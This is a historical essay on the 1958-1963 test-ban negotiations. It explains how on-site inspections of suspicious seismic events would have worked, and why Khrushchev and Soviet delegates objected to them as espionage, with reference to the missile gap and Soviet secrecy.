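# Soviet objections to on-site nuclear test inspection as espionage

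## The test-ban talks and what an inspection would have involved

Between 1958 and 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a treaty to end nuclear weapon tests. All three governments said they wanted a comprehensive ban, which would cover tests in every environment, including underground. In August 1963 they settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but left underground tests legal. They failed to agree on a comprehensive ban largely because of a dispute over on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors would visit the place of a suspicious event to find out whether it was a nuclear test. The United States and Britain would not sign a comprehensive ban without such visits. The Soviet Union resisted them for most of the period, arguing that the inspectors would be spies.

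Fallout had made nuclear testing a public issue. In 1954 an American hydrogen-bomb test in the Pacific, code-named Bravo, exposed the crew of a Japanese fishing boat to radioactive debris, and one of them died. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the three powers from 1953 to 1958, and protest spread as the tests continued. Governments also wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Washington worried most about China, and Moscow about West Germany. President Kennedy told reporters in March 1963 that in the 1970s the United States might face a world of 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed states. A ban that left underground tests legal would do more to reduce fallout than to stop the spread of weapons. A test sealed deep in rock usually releases little or no fallout, but designers still learn from it, so much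 of the weapons work could continue.

### Detecting a test and identifying one

An explosion in the open air produces radioactive debris, a pressure wave and a radio pulse, which instruments can pick up from far away. At a distance, a deep underground explosion produces only a tremor. A seismometer may detect that tremor without showing whether an earthquake or a bomb caused it. Determining the cause is called identifying the event, and it gave the negotiators far more trouble than detection did.

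Seismologists in 1958 relied mainly on the direction of the first motion to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards on every side, so every station should record a push first. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, and some stations record a push while others record a pull. One clear pull therefore rules out a bomb. A full set of pushes does not prove an explosion, however, because it may only mean that no station stood on the pulling side, or that background noise hid the faint start of the signal. Scientists also had very little data for calibration. Jacobson and Stein (1966) point out in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* that every estimate of the tremor from a bomb of a given size was extrapolated from a single explosion, the American Rainier shot of September 1957.

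### The control system of 1958

Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva at the Conference of Experts from 1 July to 21 August 1958 to work out how to police a test ban. Herbert Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for American intelligence readers, describes the meeting as officially technical but political throughout, with the Soviet side tending to make detection look easy and the Western side tending to make it look hard. The two sides did agree on a plan, based mainly on a worldwide network of control posts, or manned monitoring stations, on the territory of treaty parties.

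The number of posts needed worldwide depended on the smallest explosion they had to identify. For one kiloton (the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, or about a fifteenth of the Hiroshima bomb's), the Western team arrived at about 650 posts, and the Soviet team proposed 100. The West then suggested designing the network for five kilotons, which by Western criteria required 160 to 170 posts on land. The Soviet delegation, whose own figure was 130, accepted the Western number shortly before the conference closed. About ten ships would cover gaps at sea. Posts would be 1,000 kilometres apart in earthquake-prone areas and about 1,700 kilometres apart in continental regions with little seismic activity. Each would have about 30 specialists plus supporting staff.

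The Western scientists would not rely on the Soviet Union's existing seismic stations because someone other than the host had to watch the instruments. Jacobson and Stein explain that a station's own staff could reverse the sign of first motion by switching a few wires, which would make a bomb's push look like an earthquake's pull.

The experts estimated that even this system, which would identify 90 per cent or more of seismic disturbances of five kilotons and above, might still lead to as many as 100 demands for inspection a year because of the disturbances it could not identify. It would be much less effective below five kilotons. It would detect a one-kiloton underground explosion but could distinguish only a small percentage of such explosions from earthquakes. Without on-site inspection, as Scoville noted, nobody could positively identify a deep underground test of any size, because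 the tester could always call it an earthquake. According to Burr and Montford, the experts' report was vague about who would work at the posts and how the international control body would decide that an event needed inspecting, which left both questions to the diplomats.

Estimates of how many seismic events would go unidentified also changed during the talks. American underground tests in the autumn of 1958 persuaded US scientists that earthquakes the size of a small bomb were more common, and the first motion of a seismic signal harder to read, than the experts had assumed. Burr and Montford judge that this new information was wrong. By August 1962 Arthur Dean, the chief American delegate, estimated that there were 50 to 75 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union. Washington had earlier expected roughly two and a half times as many. Better long-range detection let the West ask for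 less equipment and fewer people on Soviet soil, and the negotiators began to discuss two substitutes for internationally run control posts.

One way to reduce on-site inspections was the black box, an unmanned, sealed seismic station on the territory of a treaty party. Three American and three Soviet scientists proposed it in September 1962 at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of unofficial East–West meetings of scientists. They thought a control commission with such stations would need "very few on-site inspections", though still some. The other was national means, which meant monitoring by a state's own instruments from outside the other side's territory. Britain's ambassador in Washington, David Ormsby Gore, wrote to Kennedy's national security adviser that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, held in March 1962 that national means were enough and international verification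 was unnecessary (*Letter from Amb. Ormsby Gore to Bundy, March 24*).

### One inspection, step by step

No test-ban inspection took place in these years, so descriptions of one come from proposals. Alexander Akalovsky, who served on the American side, explained the idea simply in an oral history for ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections: if you had "a wiggle on the seismograph that looked suspicious to you", you could send a team to the spot. Charles Stelle, a US delegate, set out Washington's terms in more detail on 13 March 1963, with the chief Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, present. His speech is in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1963).

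Suppose instruments register a tremor on Kamchatka, the Pacific peninsula where Dean expected most of the unidentified Soviet events to occur. The first step would be to exclude plainly natural events, using criteria the three powers had already agreed on. These covered any event deeper than 60 kilometres, certain large events in the deep ocean, and the foreshocks and aftershocks of large earthquakes that had met either of those two criteria.

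If the tremor is not ruled out as natural, the United States or Britain designates it. (The Soviet Union would designate events on American or British soil.) The designating side hands over data from at least four seismic stations that fix the location, with a statement that the agreed criteria do not show the event to be natural. The host then supplies its own data and any explanation. Black boxes might help at this stage. Stelle proposed seven of them in the Soviet Union, each with a sealed recorder that foreign personnel would visit up to eight times a year, and an identical recorder outside the station whose readings the host's staff would send in perhaps once a week. If the designating side is still not satisfied, it can call for an inspection, which uses one of its seven for the year.

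A team of 20 to 28 people now travels to Kamchatka. About fourteen are American and British technical experts, one of whom leads the team, and the others come from countries outside both NATO and the Warsaw Pact. The host may send as many observers as there are inspectors. The team brings its own instruments, and the host provides helicopters and trucks. Stelle did not specify the route, but he allowed the host to close off a sensitive defence installation inside the search area.

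That area is an ellipse of 500 square kilometres, up to 30 kilometres long and, at that length, about 21 kilometres wide. It has to be this large because seismic data locate an event only roughly. Inspectors may move freely within it, fly over it at low level, and survey the ground and what lies beneath it. According to Scoville, they would look for recently used mine shafts or tunnels, excavations, instruments, and traces of the supplies and transport that a test requires. He expected the search to be easier in empty country than in inhabited places, where signs of human activity are weak evidence of a test.

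Surface signs can only raise suspicion. Proof requires radioactive debris, which after a deep explosion stays in a small volume of rock, perhaps many hundreds of feet down. To drill for it, the team leader must give notice within five weeks of the start, and the host country then lets in more people and heavy equipment. An inspection that went this far would keep foreigners in the area for weeks.

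An inspection might also find nothing. The Stanford Research Institute studied the problem during the American tests of late 1958 and, according to Jacobson and Stein, concluded that a team would have a relatively small chance of recovering debris from a hidden test. The scheme's designers wanted a government that was thinking of cheating to face some risk of exposure each time, so they did not need every search to succeed. Stelle argued that the fewer inspections there were, the more each one had to deter.

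These terms had changed from one Western draft to the next. Under the draft of April 1961, inspectors could normally search 200 square kilometres, or 500 in certain cases, and the team included nationals of the rival nuclear side. The West was then asking for 12 to 20 inspections a year. The draft of August 1962 left the area and the quota blank and let an international official pick the team from any country except the host. Stelle's version brought back the experts from the rival side. The Americans had already presented his arrangements to Soviet officials in private, and he told the committee that the Soviets had not replied.

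### The talks in outline

The three powers opened their conference in Geneva on 31 October 1958, with a moratorium on testing in prospect. By the spring of 1960 they had agreed on the outline of a treaty that would ban all tests except small underground ones, which it would suspend for a time. According to Burr and Montford, the leaders still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the suspension. They might have done so at a summit in Paris that May. But on 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane over Soviet territory, and the prospect of agreement at the summit disappeared.

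Kennedy took office in January 1961, and that April the United States and Britain proposed a full draft treaty. On 1 September, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev broke the moratorium. Kennedy resumed underground tests two weeks later and atmospheric tests the following spring. Moscow had earlier been willing to accept a few inspections, but late in 1961 it rejected them and insisted that each country monitor the ban with its own equipment.

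The United Nations' *The period of the conference on the discontinuance of Nuclear Weapon tests* (1970) records that the three-power conference ended in January 1962. Its work passed to a subcommittee of the new Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee. The committee first met in Geneva on 14 March 1962 and had five Western members, five Eastern members and eight from neither bloc, although France never took its seat. On 27 August the United States and Britain offered the committee two treaties, one for a comprehensive ban with inspections and one for a three-environment ban without them. The Soviet delegation rejected both.

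The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made Kennedy and Khrushchev more eager for an agreement. In letters to Kennedy that winter, Khrushchev indicated that he was again open to two or three inspections a year, while the United States asked for eight to ten, then seven. American and Soviet officials, joined for part of the time by British officials, met ten times in January 1963, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on those talks. They discussed inspection procedures and automatic stations without agreeing on a number of inspections. In April, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered to send senior envoys to Moscow.

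Averell Harriman represented Kennedy at the talks, and Lord Hailsham represented Macmillan. Khrushchev received them on 15 July 1963 and told them that he would permit no inspections and was withdrawing his offer of two or three. Harriman telegraphed that day that there was "obviously no use arguing point", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. The envoys put on record that their governments would still prefer a comprehensive ban, then turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water as a first step. The negotiators initialled it on 25 July, and the three foreign ministers signed it in Moscow on 5 August.

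## The Soviet case that inspectors would be spies

Khrushchev explained his refusal in the same conversation on 15 July 1963. Harriman had stressed a line in Kennedy's letter saying that the United States did not intend to use inspection for espionage. Khrushchev found such assurances hard to believe. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* (1963) that they reminded Khrushchev of a cat that said it would eat only the mice and not the bacon lying in the room. He would not trust that cat, because it would snatch the bacon once nobody was there. Harriman answered that the cat would leave the bacon alone if Khrushchev kept someone in the room. Khrushchev replied that he knew what cats were like, and that it would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

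The joke fits the disagreement fairly closely. Just as the cat may well catch mice, inspectors could look for nuclear tests in earnest and still be a danger. The danger was collateral intelligence, which is information an inspector gathers that has nothing to do with the treaty. Harriman's "someone in the room" corresponds to the host's escorts, whom the American terms of that spring already allowed. Khrushchev thought an escort's attention would lapse sooner or later. One lapse would be enough, since a government cannot take back a secret that a foreigner has seen.

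Soviet officials had been making this case for years, in several forms. It contains four claims, and different evidence bears on each of them:

- Inspectors would observe military sites on the way to a suspicious event and around it.
- Their observations would help the United States find targets for a first strike, an attack meant to destroy Soviet nuclear weapons before Moscow could use them.
- Control that comes before disarmament is only intelligence, because one side learns what the other has while nobody gives up a weapon.
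- No inspectorate is neutral, so the Soviet Union must have its own hand on the body that sends the inspectors.

### From the Baruch Plan to the U-2

In 1946 Moscow was already arguing about whether control or disarmament should come first, and about who would run the controls. That June, the American delegate Bernard Baruch put a plan to the United Nations. Only the United States had atomic bombs at the time. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work worldwide, its inspectors would look for secret work, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs after the system was running. Five days later Gromyko, then the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. A treaty would first ban atomic weapons and require existing ones to be destroyed within three months, and control would follow. Moscow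 also objected that the authority would intrude on its sovereignty, and it would not give up the veto in an organisation where Washington could usually count on a majority.

Spying became the central Soviet complaint in 1955. At the Geneva summit that July, President Eisenhower proposed the Open Skies plan, under which the two countries would exchange plans of their military establishments and photograph each other's territory from the air. Khrushchev dismissed the idea as espionage, and the Soviet government complained that aerial photography would do nothing to reduce armaments. A year later the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) began to photograph the Soviet Union without permission from the U-2, an aircraft that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach. When the Soviet Union shot one down in May 1960, it recovered the wreckage, captured the pilot, and gained what it regarded as proof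 that the Americans intended to spy.

Khrushchev connected those episodes to the test ban in a private conversation in July 1961 with John McCloy, a Wall Street lawyer and banker who was Kennedy's adviser on disarmament. McCloy told him that he had been a member of the Baruch committee. They talked for nearly twelve hours over two days, much of the time about Berlin, while two Soviet officials, Usachev and Sukhodrev, took notes. Their *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961) covers 26 July, and their *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961) covers the next morning. The notes are good evidence of what Khrushchev argued, since they were written for Soviet files and not for newspapers. They are weaker evidence of what he privately believed, because he was speaking to an American envoy during a crisis and meant him to report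 the argument.

On the first day Khrushchev said that he would not allow espionage on Soviet territory, and that there would be espionage if inspection groups roamed the country. He said that agreeing to this would give the American General Staff what it had long sought. He saw the same desire in the proposals for flights over Soviet territory and in the U-2 flight, but said that inspection under a test ban would provide "even greater opportunities".

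The U-2 flight is strong evidence for part of the Soviet case. It shows that the American government would break Soviet law and risk a summit to get military information, though not that a team of seismologists would also be spying. Khrushchev's view of the affair suggests why he gave little weight to that distinction, or to a president's word. He told McCloy that he believed Eisenhower had sincerely wanted disarmament, and that Eisenhower had chivalrously taken the blame for a flight that was the work of Allen Dulles, then the director of the CIA. If so, a president could be honest and his intelligence service could still exploit any opening he obtained. Khrushchev did not state that inference himself, but it would apply equally to the assurance that Kennedy sent with Harriman two years later.

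### What inspectors would see, and who would use it

Khrushchev did not explain why a ground inspection would be more useful to a spy than an overflight, but the proposals then under discussion suggest some reasons. A U-2 photographed whatever was visible from above along its path and was gone within hours. Under the Western draft of April 1961, an inspection team would have had weeks to search hundreds of square kilometres. People on the ground can look under roofs and trees, take measurements, see what is moving by road and rail, and talk to local residents.

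"Roam throughout the entire country" overstated what any one team could do, since the draft confined each search to a limited area, but it was a fairer description of the inspections taken together. Nobody could know where the next unidentified tremor would be, so Moscow could not say in advance which districts it would have to open. Khrushchev could also have argued that if several dozen tremors a year went unidentified and the West could inspect only some of them, the West would choose which, and might prefer those near sites it wanted to see. The claim that inspectors would observe military sites is therefore plausible on its face, but how much they would have seen depends on geography and on the rules for routes and escorts.

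The claim about targets goes beyond what an inspector sees to how a bomber or missile crew would use it. Khrushchev only implied to McCloy that the Americans wanted to choose bombing targets. When McCloy remarked that the Soviet side was accusing the Americans of seeking conditions for espionage, Khrushchev answered, "Or intelligence", and said that this was a matter of semantics. He said the Soviet Union wanted confidence that others were honestly disarming, then added, "We don't want to choose targets for bombing."

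Earlier the same day Khrushchev had talked freely to McCloy about targets. He said that the Soviet General Staff had set aside several dozen bombs for Britain, that countries with American bases would also be attacked, and that he studied which strikes to launch because he would be commander-in-chief in a war. "You have your plans, we have our own", he said. Given how he described Soviet war plans, his suspicion that American planners would mark an inspector's observations on a map was not eccentric, since he would have expected his own staff to do the same.

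He most wanted to protect the missile sites. On 27 July he said that the Soviet Union would let nobody near its missiles and launch pads as long as the United States kept bases on foreign territory, because missiles and nuclear weapons were now its main arms. Launch pads do not move, as Khrushchev pointed out to Harriman in 1963, so a planner needs to learn their positions only once. An infantry division or a squadron of aircraft may have moved by the time the information arrives.

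The claim also depended on the United States being a country that might strike first, and Soviet delegates argued that it was. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Eighteenth Meeting* (1962) records the dispute, which took place in Geneva on 29 May. Tsarapkin cited declarations by leading Americans, including Kennedy, that the United States might in certain circumstances take the initiative in a nuclear conflict with the Soviet Union. He also cited a recent book by Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb, and said it justified nuclear war for political ends. Dean complained indignantly that the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Valerian Zorin, had that morning accused Washington of believing in preventive war or a first strike. He then read out a White House statement from March, issued after a magazine published Kennedy's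 remark. It said that the United States would use all available means to defend Western Europe if a massive conventional attack threatened to overrun it. Kennedy had added that a pre-emptive attack was not American policy.

Dean's answer refutes the charge that Kennedy had announced a first strike, but it also confirms that Washington reserved the right to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing a war in Europe. Being ready to use them first in a war the other side has begun is different from planning a surprise attack to disarm an enemy in peacetime. The difference would have been less comforting to a Soviet officer guarding a launch pad, since knowing the pad's location would help the Americans in either case. Neither Khrushchev in 1961 nor Tsarapkin in this debate explicitly said that a test-ban inspector would find the target and a first strike would then hit it, so that connection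 has to be inferred from hints.

### Control without disarmament

Khrushchev was much more explicit about the order of control and disarmament, and his argument does not depend on anybody's plans for war. He told McCloy on 27 July that if all countries accepted monitoring before they began to disarm, the monitoring in that first period would be "nothing other than intelligence". The other side would see what the Soviet Union had and might then lose interest in disarming. This remark suggests a fear that inspectors would discover Soviet weakness. He wanted disarmament in three stages, with inspection in each stage covering only the weapons given up in that stage and nothing planned for the next.

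Khrushchev also offered unrestricted inspection under general and complete disarmament, meaning the abolition of all armies and armaments under agreed rules. "When there are no weapons, there is also no espionage", he said. Inspectors could then go anywhere because there would be nothing to spy on, and Soviet inspectors would have the same right in the United States. He had told McCloy the day before that there should then be no forbidden territory and no veto, and that factories and scientific institutions should be open unconditionally. He also denied that he was postponing inspection until the last weapon had gone, since a country could not sensibly disarm first and check afterwards.

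McCloy replied that there would still be weapons while disarmament was going on. He used simple arithmetic to show that inspectors who watch a country destroy weapons cannot work out how many remain unless they also know how many it had at the start. A country that declares 100 missiles and destroys 40 in front of witnesses appears to have 60 left, but if it really started with 160, it still has 120. McCloy quoted the saying that in the land of the blind the one-eyed man is king, since even one hidden bomb would matter enormously near the end of disarmament.

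Khrushchev agreed that nobody could find out how many bombs a country had hidden. He proposed destroying the missiles, aircraft, submarines and bases that could deliver them, after which the bombs would lose their importance. McCloy pointed out that a country could hide missiles too, in forests or mountains. The notes record nothing further on this point, and it is hard to see how more talk could have made progress. McCloy could not trust any reduction without a number that Khrushchev would not reveal until the reductions began. These positions were incompatible, though each was reasonable for a government that suspected the other.

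A test ban is an awkward case for the principle because it removes no weapons. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Seventh Meeting* (1962), Tsarapkin argued at Geneva on 9 April 1962 that ending tests would not cut any army by a single man or any arsenal by a single bomb. He concluded that a test ban was not a disarmament measure and so did not call for the strict international control that Moscow favoured for disarmament. Without an agreement on general disarmament, he argued, international control over a test ban would open wide opportunities for espionage and intelligence work. He insisted that he wanted strict control of a test ban, but of a kind that excluded spying, which meant that each country would monitor the ban with its own instruments.

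The reasoning is consistent with what Khrushchev had told McCloy. Inspection would expose some of a country's secrets, and in the Soviet view only disarmament justified that. A test ban removed no weapons, so it did not justify inspectors. At the same meeting, the British delegate, Joseph Godber, pointed out that the Soviet government had said it would accept international control against surprise attack, which was not disarmament either. He could not see why inspectors should be a danger in one case and harmless in the other. Tsarapkin's rule was also hard to reconcile with the Soviet record. From 1958 until well into 1961, the Soviet Union had negotiated over international control posts and inspections for a stand-alone test ban, which would not have removed any weapons either.

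### The demand for a troika

Khrushchev twice told McCloy that the reason for the change was the Congo. The United Nations had sent a force there in July 1960, soon after the country gained independence from Belgium. That September the prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, who had asked Moscow for help, lost power to rivals whom the West preferred, and in January 1961 his enemies murdered him. The Soviet government accused the United Nations secretary-general, Dag Hammarskjöld, a citizen of neutral Sweden, of using an international force in the interests of the West.

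Khrushchev proposed replacing the UN secretary-general with a "troika" of three officials, one each from the Western, socialist and neutral countries, who could act only when all three agreed. In March 1961 the Soviet delegation at Geneva asked for a similar troika to head the test-ban control system, instead of the single administrator the negotiators had been discussing.

Khrushchev concluded from the Congo that putting inspectors under a chief from neither bloc would not stop them from spying for Washington. On 26 July he told McCloy that he could not trust Hammarskjöld or anyone else who would consider himself master in the Soviet Union and use this for the Western powers while Moscow had no way to respond. The next day he asked whether McCloy would accept a secretary-general from a socialist country. He thought Americans would regard the idea as heresy, although by his count the socialist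 countries had a third of the world's population. If Washington would not have trusted a neutral office in Polish or Czechoslovak hands, it had conceded that the office-holder's nationality and sympathies mattered.

McCloy answered that the two sides had already agreed on equal representation in the control commission, so the Soviet Union would not face a hostile board. He said they disagreed only about the executive that had to send a team quickly, and its decision would depend on seismograph readings, whatever the administrator's politics. He compared the world to the American frontier, where armed men had accepted sheriffs and judges because a decision they disliked was better than a gunfight. Khrushchev did not take up the comparison. He believed the UN, which was supposed to be impartial, had taken sides in the Congo.

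Instruments could not rule out bias as fully as McCloy suggested. A seismograph often could not determine what had caused a tremor, so somebody would have to decide which doubtful signals justified a visit, and that decision could be biased. The troika would have prevented bias but defeated the inspections, because a Soviet member who could block the administration could also block a visit to a real Soviet test. Khrushchev seems to have understood this. He told McCloy that under general disarmament he would drop the troika, and that he would oppose one if the Americans then asked for it. He did not want the other side to have a veto once he needed inspection himself.

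### The position of 28 November 1961

Up to this point Khrushchev was still discussing the terms on which he might let inspectors in. On 28 November 1961, about three months after resuming tests, the Soviet government proposed a treaty without inspections. Dean and Godber described the plan at Geneva the following spring. Each country would rely on its own detection network, with no international control posts on Soviet soil, no international commission, and no obligation to admit anyone to the site of a suspicious event. Godber said Moscow had explained the proposal at the time by citing a change in the international situation. Both men opposed the plan, but Tsarapkin did not dispute their account of its terms on inspection, and in May 1962 he himself called it a position that had not permitted any inspections.

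Dean complained that it no longer mattered how carefully the West drafted its treaty. Washington could change how inspectors would be chosen, or add protections for the host country, and the Soviet delegation would still reply that the arrangement created a danger of Western espionage. From the Soviet side this was coherent, since better drafting would not help if no inspector could be neutral and no escort could watch all the time.

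The new position also depended on the premise that a test ban could work without inspectors. Tsarapkin argued this at the April meeting, saying that national networks could detect tests underground as well as in the air, under water and in space. He relied on, among others, Don Leet, a Harvard seismologist who had run the university's seismic station since 1931. Leet had just written that the US Defense Department was ignoring seismologists' opinions and misusing their data to support a political position. Khrushchev had made a similar argument to McCloy. When McCloy mentioned the theory that a country could muffle a large explosion by setting it off in an underground cavity, Khrushchev said that this was practically impossible, and that he knew because he had once been a miner. He also said that nobody could keep a test secret in the Soviet Union for long.

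Dean replied that Tsarapkin was confusing detection with identification. They argued over Gnome, an announced American underground explosion in New Mexico in December 1961, which stations abroad had recorded. Tsarapkin said he would have been suspicious of the signal even without the announcement, because New Mexico has few earthquakes. Dean answered that without the announcement the records would have looked like those of an earthquake, and that a government intending to cheat would test where earthquakes were common. Dean had the stronger argument on this point. Tsarapkin had cited scientists who thought national systems were good enough, but he declined to send Soviet experts to defend the claim in a technical meeting, which he called a diversion.

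The espionage argument and the claim about national systems support each other. If inspection risks espionage and has no benefit, a government that keeps demanding it must have another motive, and the demand itself becomes evidence of bad faith. At Geneva, Tsarapkin named two hidden motives. One was espionage. The other, which he pressed harder in May, was that the Western powers wanted to prevent an agreement and go on testing, so they demanded inspection knowing that Moscow could never accept it. These accusations do not fit together perfectly, since a government trying to get its spies in would want Moscow to agree, while one looking for a pretext would want it to refuse. Someone suspicious enough could still believe both, expecting the Americans to collect intelligence if Moscow agreed and to carry on testing if it refused.

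Moscow then softened its position slightly. On 16 April 1962, the eight members of the Geneva committee that belonged to neither bloc offered a compromise memorandum. It proposed an international commission of scientists, possibly from non-aligned countries, to study the data and consult the country concerned about any doubtful event. The memorandum was ambiguous about whether that country had to admit inspectors. The Soviet Union accepted it three days later, interpreting it to mean that inspectors could come only if the host invited them. Dean called this a social visit on an engraved invitation to some innocuous site, and said a cheat would never invite inspectors to the place where it had just tested a bomb. When Godber asked how many invitations a year Moscow had in mind, Tsarapkin called the question premature.

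The scheme was nearly worthless as a check on cheating, but it helps show what Moscow objected to. Nine months after Khrushchev told McCloy that he could trust no international official, his government approved an international commission that might consist entirely of people from neutral countries. The commission would be based outside the Soviet Union and could enter only with permission. Moscow evidently cared less about who the inspectors were than about whether they could enter uninvited.

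### The argument in premises

Put together from these statements, and in a stronger form than any one speaker gave it, the Soviet case runs as follows.

1. *Inspectors would see or record things that had nothing to do with nuclear tests.* This is a factual claim. It can be tested against the places where unidentified tremors occurred, what lay near them, and how far escorts and closed areas would have limited the view.
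2. *Some of those things would be new to Washington.* This is also factual. The comparison is with what American aircraft, and from 1960 satellites, could photograph anyway.
3. *The American government would collect and use them.* The U-2 is evidence of general willingness. Evidence that intelligence agencies meant to put their own people or instruments into inspection teams would be more to the point, and archives may contain it.
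4. *That use would make an attack on the Soviet Union more likely or more effective.* Historians can check whether planners lacked the positions of Soviet targets and whether inspections could have supplied them. Whether a president would ever have ordered a first strike is a question about intentions, and documents can answer it only in part.
5. *No choice of staff, escorts or administrators could reduce the risk to a tolerable level.* How well such safeguards work is a factual matter, on which later inspections give some evidence. What counts as tolerable is a judgement.
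6. *National instruments could police a test ban well enough without inspectors.* This is a question for seismology, once the parties have decided how small a test they can afford to miss.
7. *A test ban without disarmament would bring the Soviet Union too little to justify the risk.* This is a judgement about security, and no measurement settles it.

The conclusion is that the Soviet Union should refuse on-site inspection under a test ban and accept it only together with disarmament.

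The case does not depend on all of these premises. Khrushchev did not need the one about a first strike, for example, because a government has reasons to hide its missile sites even from a rival that will never attack it, if only to keep the rival uncertain in a crisis. The claim about national instruments is harder to give up. If it is false, refusing inspectors means either a ban that a determined cheat could evade by testing underground or, as happened in 1963, no ban on underground tests.

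The premises about what inspection would expose also don't establish how much inspection is too much. One visit by twenty foreigners to Kamchatka exposes less than twenty visits to places across the country. A government could believe everything Khrushchev said about inspectors being spies and still accept a few visits in exchange for a treaty. Khrushchev appears to have decided to do so in his letters to Kennedy in the winter of 1962–63.

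## Why secrecy was worth more to the weaker, closed state

When Khrushchev told McCloy in July 1961 that nobody would get near his missiles, the Soviet Union had four launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. He had spent more than two years implying that it had a great many. Inspectors would have ended the bluff if they had discovered the true number, and would have shown an attacker where to aim if they had found the launchers. The United States had far more weapons and hid less about them, so equal inspection rights would have put the Soviet Union in more danger.

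### What Khrushchev claimed and what he had

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can carry a nuclear warhead between Soviet and American territory. Moscow announced its first successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, a few weeks later. Americans began to fear a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and Khrushchev encouraged this fear. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of ICBMs. The CIA (1960) noted his claim in January 1960 that the Soviet Union could wipe any country that attacked it off the face of the earth.

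American analysts had very little evidence to check these claims against. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a classified history that Parkinson and Potter wrote for the CIA in the early 1970s, recounts that an agency paper of June 1959 accepted the mass production as fact. By February 1960 the agency still had not identified a single Soviet ICBM launch site, but the American intelligence agencies issued a forecast of Soviet missile numbers that month anyway. Its lower figures assumed that one factory was making the missiles, and its higher figures assumed two. Air Force intelligence thought even the higher figures were too low for the years after mid-1961. Analysts worked out the real numbers later in the 1960s.

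| Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Joint forecast, February 1960 | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

The lowest forecast of deployed Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961 was 35 times the real figure. The analysts had relied on the continued testing of the first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, and did not know that Moscow had decided to deploy only a few.

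Khrushchev's son Sergei, an engineer on Soviet missile projects, once asked his father how he could boast of producing missiles like sausages when the country had half a dozen at most. In *The Cold War Through the Looking Glass*, an essay he wrote in the Yeltsin years, Sergei recalls that his father laughed and said he was not planning to start a war, so the number of missiles did not matter as long as the Americans thought he could hit back hard. The bluff also saved money. Khrushchev believed that matching American forces would ruin the country, and he wanted to spend on housing and farming instead. By Sergei's figures, the Soviet Union had 2,471 nuclear warheads in 1961 and the United States had 24,173.

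The Soviet Union could still reach Western Europe with shorter-range missiles and aircraft. The *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* records Khrushchev threatening to destroy Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Turkey if they attacked. He called the Soviet Union a match for the United States, but said that neither country could wipe the other off the face of the earth. Eighteen months earlier, he had claimed in public that the Soviet Union could do this to any attacker.

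### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, the weaker side has 20 launchers. The attacker sends two warheads to every launcher whose location it knows, and each warhead has an independent 80 per cent chance of destroying its target. A targeted launcher survives only if both warheads fail, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04.

If the attacker knows where all 20 launchers are and each has a 0.04 chance of surviving, an average of 0.8 launchers survive (20 × 0.04). If ten are hidden, those ten survive along with an average of 0.4 of the other ten, for a total of 10.4.

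A leader considering an attack would also care about the chance of destroying every launcher, which an average doesn't show. If all 20 locations are known, that chance is 0.96 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 44 per cent. A reckless attacker might gamble on that. If ten launchers are hidden, the chance is zero, and at least ten missiles will remain to fire back.

The stronger side has 200 launchers and faces 20 missiles with one warhead each. Even if the enemy knows where all 200 launchers are and aims each missile at a different one, it destroys 16 on average. Perfect secrecy would therefore save the stronger side at most 8 per cent of its force, but would save the weaker side 96 per cent.

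Under the same assumptions, an attacker who knew the locations of all four Soviet launchers in mid-1961 would have needed eight warheads for an 85 per cent chance of destroying them all. Attacking the 38 launchers of mid-1962 would have taken 76 warheads, with about a 21 per cent chance of destroying them all. Attacking the 91 launchers of mid-1963 would have taken 182 warheads, with a chance of about 2 per cent. These calculations leave out Soviet bombers and submarines, and the 80 per cent figure is only an assumption, but they show why hiding the launchers mattered most when there were fewest of them.

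The number of launchers matters as well as their locations, because an attacker who has found some needs to know whether there are others. In mid-1961 an American planner who believed the forecast and had located four launchers would have assumed that well over a hundred remained and that an attack would be suicidal. If he had learned that the total was four, he would have known that he had found them all. Inspectors could therefore have endangered the Soviet force without finding a missile, by giving Washington reason to believe that there were few.

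Exposure could also have hurt Moscow even if no one attacked. In 1961 Khrushchev was pressing the West over Berlin, and his threats carried more weight while Western governments believed his claims about Soviet missiles.

### What equal rights would have yielded

The Soviet Union was secretive as well as weak. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA publication on the missile gap by Bird and Bird, describes how Stalin restored harsh security rules after the Second World War. Westerners could not travel in most of the country, and Soviet citizens who talked to them risked trouble with the secret police. Khrushchev relaxed these rules only a little. A foreign inspector in a Soviet provincial town would therefore have seen things that few Western officials could see any other way.

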